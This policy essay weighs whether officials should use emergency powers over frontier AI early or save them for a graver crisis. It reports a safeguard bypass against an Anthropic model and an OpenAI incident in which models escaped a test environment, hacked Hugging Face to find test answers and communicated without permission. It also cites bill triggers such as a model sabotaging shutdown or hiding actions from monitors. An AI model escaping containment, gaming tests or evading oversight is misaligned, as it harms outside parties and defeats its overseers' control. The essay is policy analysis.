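# Whether to Save Emergency Powers for a Graver AI Crisis

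## Emergency powers over AI and the argument for holding them back

An emergency power is a legal authority, meant for exceptional events, to act faster or more coercively than ordinary procedure allows. Governors use such powers to evacuate people before a hurricane, and central bankers use them to lend during a financial panic. Several governments now also hold emergency powers over artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

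An official with an emergency power over AI faces a hard choice after an early incident, meaning an AI-related harm or near miss that is serious but well short of the worst crisis officials fear. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, has broken into the computers of several outside companies, and the official can order the developer to withdraw the model. The order might prevent more break-ins, but it would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and it might bring a lawsuit or persuade legislators that no official should have that authority. The official's successor might then be unable to give the same order in a graver crisis, when it would prevent far more harm. Holding back means choosing not to use an available emergency power, or using less of it, to keep it for that later crisis.

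### How officials lose a power

Curtailment, in which a legislature, a court or voters narrow or remove the power, is the loss that people notice most. For example, a legislature can put a time limit on emergency orders, and a court can strike down the statute that authorizes them.

Officials can also keep their legal powers but lose the willingness of the public and companies to follow orders. AI regulators depend heavily on compliance because private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. They studied the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that officials decided quickly where others accepted their authority as legitimate,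 while responses fragmented or stalled where others contested it.

Disuse is the weakening of a power because nobody uses, practises or defends it. Many emergency laws contain a sunset clause, an expiry date that takes effect unless the legislature votes to renew. One such law is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act originally had seven parts, and Congress renewed three in 1953. The other four expired, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The act's authority has also lapsed altogether at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Congress may well have wanted some of those powers to end, but a sunset clause can end a power without anyone voting against it.

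### Powers over frontier models in late 2026

The US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so federal officials rely on older, broader statutes. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose that requirement quickly through an is-informed letter, a private notice to a company that a given export now needs a licence. The department used its export-control authority in the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline.

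The DPA is the other main American instrument. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, so it would be better suited to demanding computing capacity in an emergency than to banning a model. The act's legal footing has been unsteady, and its last extension ran only from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Trump administration was still invoking the act in October to raise fuel production, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production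 Act to boost U.S. gas*.

The European Union has more explicit powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, although legislators had postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, can first demand documents, then evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and then request measures from the provider. These measures include restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it and recalling it (European Commission, *Article 93*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. Requests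 for documents are ordinary supervision, so only the most severe of these powers are emergency powers in the sense used here.

The Commission has started with its mildest tools. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the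 Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents. By mid-October it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment.

China has placed AI within its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued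 guidelines that apply those phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues find preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because current rules mostly address harmful content and conventional security problems. Chinese officials have less reason to fear losing emergency powers than their American or European counterparts, since no independent legislature or court could take them away.

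### The argument for holding back

The case for saving a power rests on four premises.

1. Using an emergency power on an early incident provokes opposition among the people and companies who bear the cost.
2. That opposition leads to curtailment, or to a lasting loss of compliance.
3. A graver AI crisis is likely to come before anyone restores the power.
4. The power would prevent much more harm in that crisis than it would prevent now.

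If all four hold, an official may do better to tolerate some harm today. How much depends on how the good the power would do now compares with its later value multiplied by the chance of losing it.

American governors' experience with COVID-19 shows that heavy use of emergency powers can provoke opposition that gets them cut back. In 2020 all fifty governors declared emergencies over the same event for the first time, and forty-three issued stay-at-home orders. Public support was wide at first. As the orders continued, opponents filed about 1,000 lawsuits, and in the 2020 and 2021 sessions legislators introduced more than 750 bills to limit governors' powers. Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts fifteen states whose legislatures took powers from the governor, and adds Michigan, where the state supreme court struck down a 1945 emergency statute by four votes to three. Those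 sixteen states hold about 43 per cent of the US population. Pennsylvania voters approved, by roughly 52 to 48 per cent, a constitutional amendment that ends an emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, considers the cuts an overcorrection but accepts that much of the legislators' concern was well founded. The orders ran for months and then years under statutes designed for storms and floods, and the pushback was particularly strong where Republican legislatures faced Democratic governors. The episode is therefore good evidence about long and sweeping use under divided government, but weaker evidence about a short order to a single company. Restraint did not always protect a power either, since fourteen states barred their governors from changing firearm rules during an emergency although no governor had tried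 to.

The premise that a graver crisis is coming rests mostly on scenarios. Wilkinson and colleagues describe AI failures that cascade through financial markets, autonomous weapons that misidentify a target and start an international conflict, and a simultaneous breakdown at the major AI providers that disables banking, healthcare and food distribution. These scenarios make a graver crisis credible, but its probability and date remain matters of judgement. The date is important because a legislature that curtails a power can later restore it, so the loss matters only if the crisis arrives before the power is restored.

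The same scenarios also cast doubt on the claim that the power would be worth more later. An order to withdraw a model would be valuable if the model had escaped its developer's control, but useless or even harmful if hospitals and banks were already failing because their AI providers had gone down. An official who saves a power for later is betting that it will help in whatever crisis comes.

### The argument for acting early

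Those who favour early use can answer with premises of their own.

1. Harm from an early incident can grow, so that delay turns it into the graver crisis.
2. Powers decay when officials do not use them.
3. Inaction can discredit officials too, and then cost them the support they hoped to keep.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a scenario of growing harm. A developer has a new model that speeds up its AI research about tenfold. Tests suggest the model can find weaknesses in the software that contains it and is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company's safety teams fear it may soon be able to copy itself to an outside data centre. The developer uses the model internally anyway, because it expects a less careful competitor to build something similar. Research accelerates further, and eventually nobody can control the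 process. At the time of the tests, no outsider has been harmed, and an official would have strong political reasons to wait. Yet an emergency order might work at that point and might achieve nothing once the model had copied itself elsewhere.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the early incident and the graver crisis are separate events. The argument for holding back assumes that they are, and that the saved power keeps its value in the time between them. If they are two stages of one event, there is nothing to save the power for. Wasil and colleagues present their scenario as illustrative, and it depends on assumptions they call plausible but uncertain, such as AI capabilities improving faster than the techniques for controlling them. For an incident like the break-ins described above, an official would have to ask whether the cause was a fault the developer could correct or a capability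 that was still increasing.

The claim about decay has some support in law. American judges sometimes rely on historical practice to decide how far a branch of government's authority extends. *The Two Edges of Tradition*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the consequence "use it or lose it". A government that leaves a power unused for long enough can lose it, and long use can secure a power that was doubtful. That reasoning concerns constitutional disputes over decades, so it applies only loosely to a regulator whose enforcement powers are a few months old.

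For a new regulator, the more immediate risk is that companies stop taking it seriously. Christoph warns that if the AI Office's first formal dialogues yield only vague assurances, providers will conclude that it is unwilling to confront them. He compares this with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of the law applying to the largest platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those cases produced a fine in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality adjusted their behaviour. Moderate early use may therefore strengthen a power without provoking the reaction that a recall would. Officials can also slow the loss of readiness without using a power on anyone. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular emergency drills and plans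 that specify what would trigger a response. An agency that followed that advice could hold back for years and still know how to act.

Schwab's history of governors' powers before 2020 also weakens the case for restraint. For two centuries, American legislatures mostly responded to crises by giving governors more authority, adding infrastructure powers after natural disasters and security powers after terrorist threats. Between 2014 and early 2018, eight governors used emergency powers against the opioid epidemic, and some states that reviewed the practice concluded that those powers were the right tool. Legislatures appear never to have curtailed governors' powers on the scale they did in 2021, so an official who assumes that any use of emergency powers will provoke a backlash is generalising from an unusual case.

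The pandemic also offers some evidence that inaction hurts leaders politically. In its early months, the public favoured governors who managed the response more aggressively, and governors had substantially higher approval ratings than President Trump, who had played down the threat. But the governors' approval ratings were a poor guide to what legislators did a year later. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments set the conditions for emergency action in advance, with defined triggers and democratic accountability, so that officials don't have to improvise their authority during the crisis. Such triggers would give officials a public reason to act early or to wait, though governments would have to write them for a kind of emergency that none has yet faced.

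## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The order kept Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, off the market for nineteen days. The incident behind the order was a near miss at most, since Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. The reaction in Congress offers some evidence on whether using an emergency power early leads to limits on that power.

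### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In his executive order, he disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system.

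Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a day-long scramble preceded the order.

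At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

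Officials may have intended the shutdown to include Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. It also cites an unnamed official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A general shutdown would serve that aim better than a ban on foreigners would, but the aim is known only from one official's account.

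On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated those terms in private, so other developers could not tell what would trigger an order against them or what would end it.

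### How an is-informed letter works

Commerce can write a new export control as a general rule, but it usually publishes a proposal and invites comments first. An is-informed letter avoids that delay. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce fairly regularly uses these letters to tell American firms that they need a licence to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that a public restriction often follows. The procedure was familiar by June, but no earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

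The letter cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this rule concerns listed countries, but the order covered a Canadian engineer as fully as a Chinese intelligence officer. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

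It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, stay on the servers. The Commerce Department itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that authority.

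Commerce could reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a rival could put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, and distillation is similarly laborious. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers another theory, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for building tools for cyberattacks. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but a ban on all foreign access would still depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

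### The government's reasons and the objections

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico the government turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate.

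Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, in which the letter contained no specifics and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that exposed minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models two days before the letter arrived.

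Cybersecurity experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter whose signers included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signers argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders were using the best models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signers within two days, and the total later passed 100. Stamos said that Fable 5 could write a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the restricted Mythos models could assemble a complete automated attack. The signers also said that models from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi could match the capability that had alarmed the White House.

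Anthropic reported on 30 June that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts had reached a similar view and the government published no technical finding against it. On the public evidence, the order prevented little harm. If that is right, officials had an ordinary reason not to issue it and did not need to consider saving the power for later.

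The government's best argument is that, on the afternoon of 12 June, officials had only hours to judge whether the bypass was narrow. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a broader bypass might have given the public capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations. That is a good reason for a temporary restriction while experts check, but it doesn't explain why the restriction on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June.

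In July, Jeffrey Kessler testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not required it, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another office within Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, that later testing gave the order little support.

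### Congress asks questions

On 18 June, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Scott Franklin, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions, which appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked which statutes the department relied on and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked what tests supported the finding of risk, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Finally, they wanted to know what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide.

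The letter challenged how Commerce had used its authority but did not propose removing that authority. It requested an answer by 26 June and offered a classified discussion if necessary. Lieu later helped introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to keep the technical means to shut down their models. He evidently objected to the handling of this order more than to the idea of an emergency shutdown.

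An amendment that Rep. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, proposed to the annual defence bill looks at first like a case of curtailment. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has a drafting date of 16 June, four days after the order. It would require Commerce to handle licences under an is-informed letter through the same interagency process as other licences. The letter would lapse after 60 days unless the department published it or issued a regulation setting out its terms, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defence and energy.

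But McCaul had written the clause two months before the order. The US House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), which he introduced on 15 April, contains the 60-day provision word for word. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to LegiList's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). The 18 June deadline for amendments to the defence bill explains the June date.

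Rep. Michael McCaul's reasons in April concerned chips and China. In *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), published by his office, he complained that one company could receive a private letter while its competitor kept selling, and that the Pentagon and the State Department had no say. Both complaints also fit the Anthropic order well, so the order may have strengthened his case. But it could not have prompted the bill, which already had almost unanimous support in committee.

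The clause would also have constrained Commerce less than it seems. Read literally, the 60 days begin when the department issues a licence or other authorisation under the letter, which could be some time after the letter itself. Sen. Kevin Cramer's office, announcing a bipartisan Senate version in June, describes a stricter rule in which the letters themselves go through interagency review and end within 60 days unless BIS publishes the restriction. Even a 60-day limit running from 12 June would not have affected the order, since Commerce lifted it after 18 days. Mandatory review before sending a letter would be a greater constraint, because it could take away the speed that makes the letter useful in an emergency.

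The clause does not appear to have become law by late 2026. LegiList gives the April committee vote as the latest action on McCaul's separate bill. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. *McCaul Applauds House Passage of FY27 NDAA, Inclusion of Provisions He Championed* (2026), from Rep. Michael McCaul's office, welcomed the vote, but it is uncertain whether the clause on is-informed letters was among those provisions. Picon (2026) reported in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* that the defence bill then faced trouble in the Senate, where Democrats were protesting against the war with Iran.

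Many of the same legislators still wanted Commerce to control more exports. A bipartisan amendment in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) would have required BIS to demand licences for certain chips. Its sponsors included McCaul and Obernolte, as well as Gregory Meeks and Keith Self, who both criticised BIS at the July hearing. Five days after the Anthropic order, more than 20 national security experts, former officials and advocates urged congressional leaders to add five AI export-control measures to the defence bill, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). Meeks supported export controls but objected to the administration making major policy through private letters instead of writing rules that applied equally to everyone.

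### The courts and the companies

A court could have limited the power more than anything in McCaul's bill would. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying that the loss of Fable 5 was making its business less viable. It argued that no statute the government might cite authorised the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers.

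If Legion had won a broad ruling, Commerce could have lost its claim to control remote access to any model, including a far more dangerous one. The department reduced that risk by ending the order a week after the lawsuit began, since American courts usually decline to rule on disputes that are already over. The risk came as much from the order's weak legal basis as from its severity. An official who expects to need a legally doubtful power in a graver crisis has good reason not to test it in a case with weak facts. But waiting leaves the legal basis just as weak, and someone could bring the same lawsuit during that crisis. Commerce could address this by asking Congress for clear authority beforehand.

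Companies became more compliant in the short run. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) interprets the Anthropic order as an implicit threat behind such requests. Kessler similarly told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme. The administration reportedly completed that scheme in early August but declined to publish it. Officials had more influence over model releases in August than in May, the opposite of what the backlash premise predicts.

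The gain may not last. Maldonado warns in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if the government responds to their openness with recalls. The Atlantic Council raises the same concern about disclosures to CAISI. On 30 June, Anthropic instead promised more cooperation, including earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers and computing capacity for their research. But it made those promises as Commerce lifted the controls, so they are weak evidence of what a company would volunteer without pressure.

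There has also been little time for a political reaction. Less than six months have passed since June, and most of the laws that curbed governors' pandemic powers came in the year after the first stay-at-home orders. Still, the Anthropic order was short and affected one company's products, so opponents had much less to organise around than they did during months of closed schools and businesses. The episode supports the first premise of the case for holding back, because people burdened by the order did object. It gives little support to the second, that their opposition leads to the powers being curtailed. The order's critics might also have reacted less strongly if the government had not already been in a separate dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models.

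### Calls for a clearer power

Many of the expert critics called for new legislation that would give the government a firmer power under stricter conditions. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of the administration, accepted that presidents may need a clear ability to restrict a model temporarily. It wanted that ability to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

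Under the Atlantic Council's more specific proposal, Commerce would publish which capabilities trigger a review, what separates a bug the developer can patch from a national security emergency, what notice a company receives and how it can appeal. CAISI would assess the model, and BIS could restrict it only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending public access, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. An order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

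Most of those conditions would slow an official very little in a real emergency. But the requirement of ongoing harm would probably have prevented the June order, as presumably intended, and it could also prevent action against a model that was close to escaping its developer's control and had not yet hurt anyone. The scenario from Wasil and colleagues suggests that an order could be most useful then. A standard that also covered imminent harm, with a high bar for the evidence, would avoid the problem.

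Rasser proposes an independent review agency with its own emergency authority. Developers would normally submit a model for a 30-day review before release. For an acute threat, the agency could carry out a 72-hour review, impose a temporary order and then produce a written determination within 30 days. He argues that three days is enough because reviewers would be checking one specific claim against test results they already held. Three days may still be too long if a model is copying itself between data centres, so the law would also need to allow action before review.

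His agency would also match the remedy to the danger.

| What reviewers find | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditional release, narrower access and fuller logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
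| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

Such a scale needs agreement on how serious a bypass is, and no common standard existed in June. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A shared score would have given officials and Anthropic a specific measure to debate on 12 June. But the companies writing the standard would also be subject to it, and the government would need its own testers to check their scores.

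The administration showed less interest in new rules. Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security."

### Narrower steps and their costs

The government could have started by giving Anthropic the evidence in confidence and setting a deadline for a fix, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in ordinary software. Maldonado favours this approach, with escalation only if the fix fails. Sacks says officials did ask first and Anthropic refused, while Anthropic says it never received evidence of a bypass that had led to harm. A deadline leaves the model available in the meantime. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence and developing better safeguards. Keeping the model available for those two weeks would have been a serious risk unless other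 public models could already do the same things, in which case the risk would have been minor.

Anthropic might instead have blocked the disputed behaviour at once and accepted that the model would be less useful. It eventually did something similar, adding a filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive security, the work that Stamos and his fellow signers wanted to protect. Even so, a somewhat over-cautious model would have hurt users less than having no model. British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

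Commerce could also have restricted access to vetted organisations, as it did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Maldonado takes the settlement as proof that narrower options existed. Restricting Fable 5 this way from the start would have kept it available to hospitals and security teams while officials investigated. But the government would have had to decide quickly who qualified, and smaller firms like Legion might well have remained cut off.

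Mayer Brown suggests a published control covering any model above stated technical thresholds. This would have treated developers equally and let them know what to avoid. But Commerce would first have had to work out the thresholds, so this option was better suited to the weeks after the order than to the first evening. An order limited to the countries named in the military-intelligence rule would have had a sounder legal basis, but Anthropic would still have had to work out who its users were.

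The original letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted those employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later. It could have done so on the first day with almost no downside, because the public would still have had no access to either model.

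## The July 2026 OpenAI intrusion, which brought no shutdown order

Three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI disclosed a more harmful incident. Two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. US officials did not order OpenAI to shut anything down. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would give the government explicit power to order a shutdown.

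### What happened and who stopped it

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. During an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, the models got around the controls keeping them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed most of the intrusion to the unreleased model. The models obtained a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

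The two companies ended the intrusion themselves. Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents on its own systems, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. It then deactivated the unreleased model, restricted access to it and delayed some training runs. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, while two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour.

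A shutdown order on 21 July would therefore have come too late to stop the attack. The government could still have required OpenAI to keep the model offline, preserve evidence and admit inspectors, which might have been useful because OpenAI's understanding of the incident changed considerably over the following weeks. By late August it had found that agents had been communicating without permission since May, and that one of its teams had noticed some of this at the time. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. An order to pause testing in early July might have prevented the break-in, but officials would have needed information that OpenAI's own leaders lacked.

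### The American response

The White House's immediate response was to have Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, briefed and monitoring the situation, according to an unnamed White House official in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The official did not explain why the White House did no more. Nothing in that account suggests that the administration was saving a power for a graver crisis, so the lack of a shutdown order is not evidence that anyone held back as a strategy.

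Simpler explanations for the lack of a shutdown order are that the attack was over and the administration had few suitable legal tools. The export controls Commerce had used in June were a poor fit because the unreleased model was for OpenAI's internal use. Commerce could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from using it, but that would not have stopped a model from escaping a test.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a more obvious target for an order, since the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 that same month. But OpenAI had tested the model with fewer safeguards than it used for customers, so withdrawing the public version would have cut off many people for little gain in safety.

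European officials came slightly closer to giving a reason for restraint. In September, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", implying that the incidents involving OpenAI's agents were not extreme. But that is a judgement about proportion, which an official could make without fear of losing the power to recall models.

### The Medicare breach

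In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

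For about three months, Australian officials did not know there was anything to respond to, so they could neither use an emergency power nor choose to save one. Their later reaction suggests that even an incident that does little damage can make a government more willing to regulate. That reaction is weaker evidence about emergency powers in particular, since a crackdown could consist entirely of ordinary rules.

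### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July the California Democrat Ted Lieu, who had also questioned the June order, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to shut down a model or take a milder step, such as suspending certain users. The secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. They would first have to determine that one of four things had happened:

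- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

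An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the technical means for a shutdown, could cost up to $2 million a day.

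These procedures are clearer than anything that governed the June order, and they would barely slow an official down. The secretary would also have to report to Congress on each order. But the bill sets no expiration date for the orders or for the power itself. The Atlantic Council's proposal would limit orders to 30 days.

The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it applies to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials could argue that the test had effectively ended once the agents were inside another company's servers, but that would not change the fact that OpenAI never offered the model to anyone.

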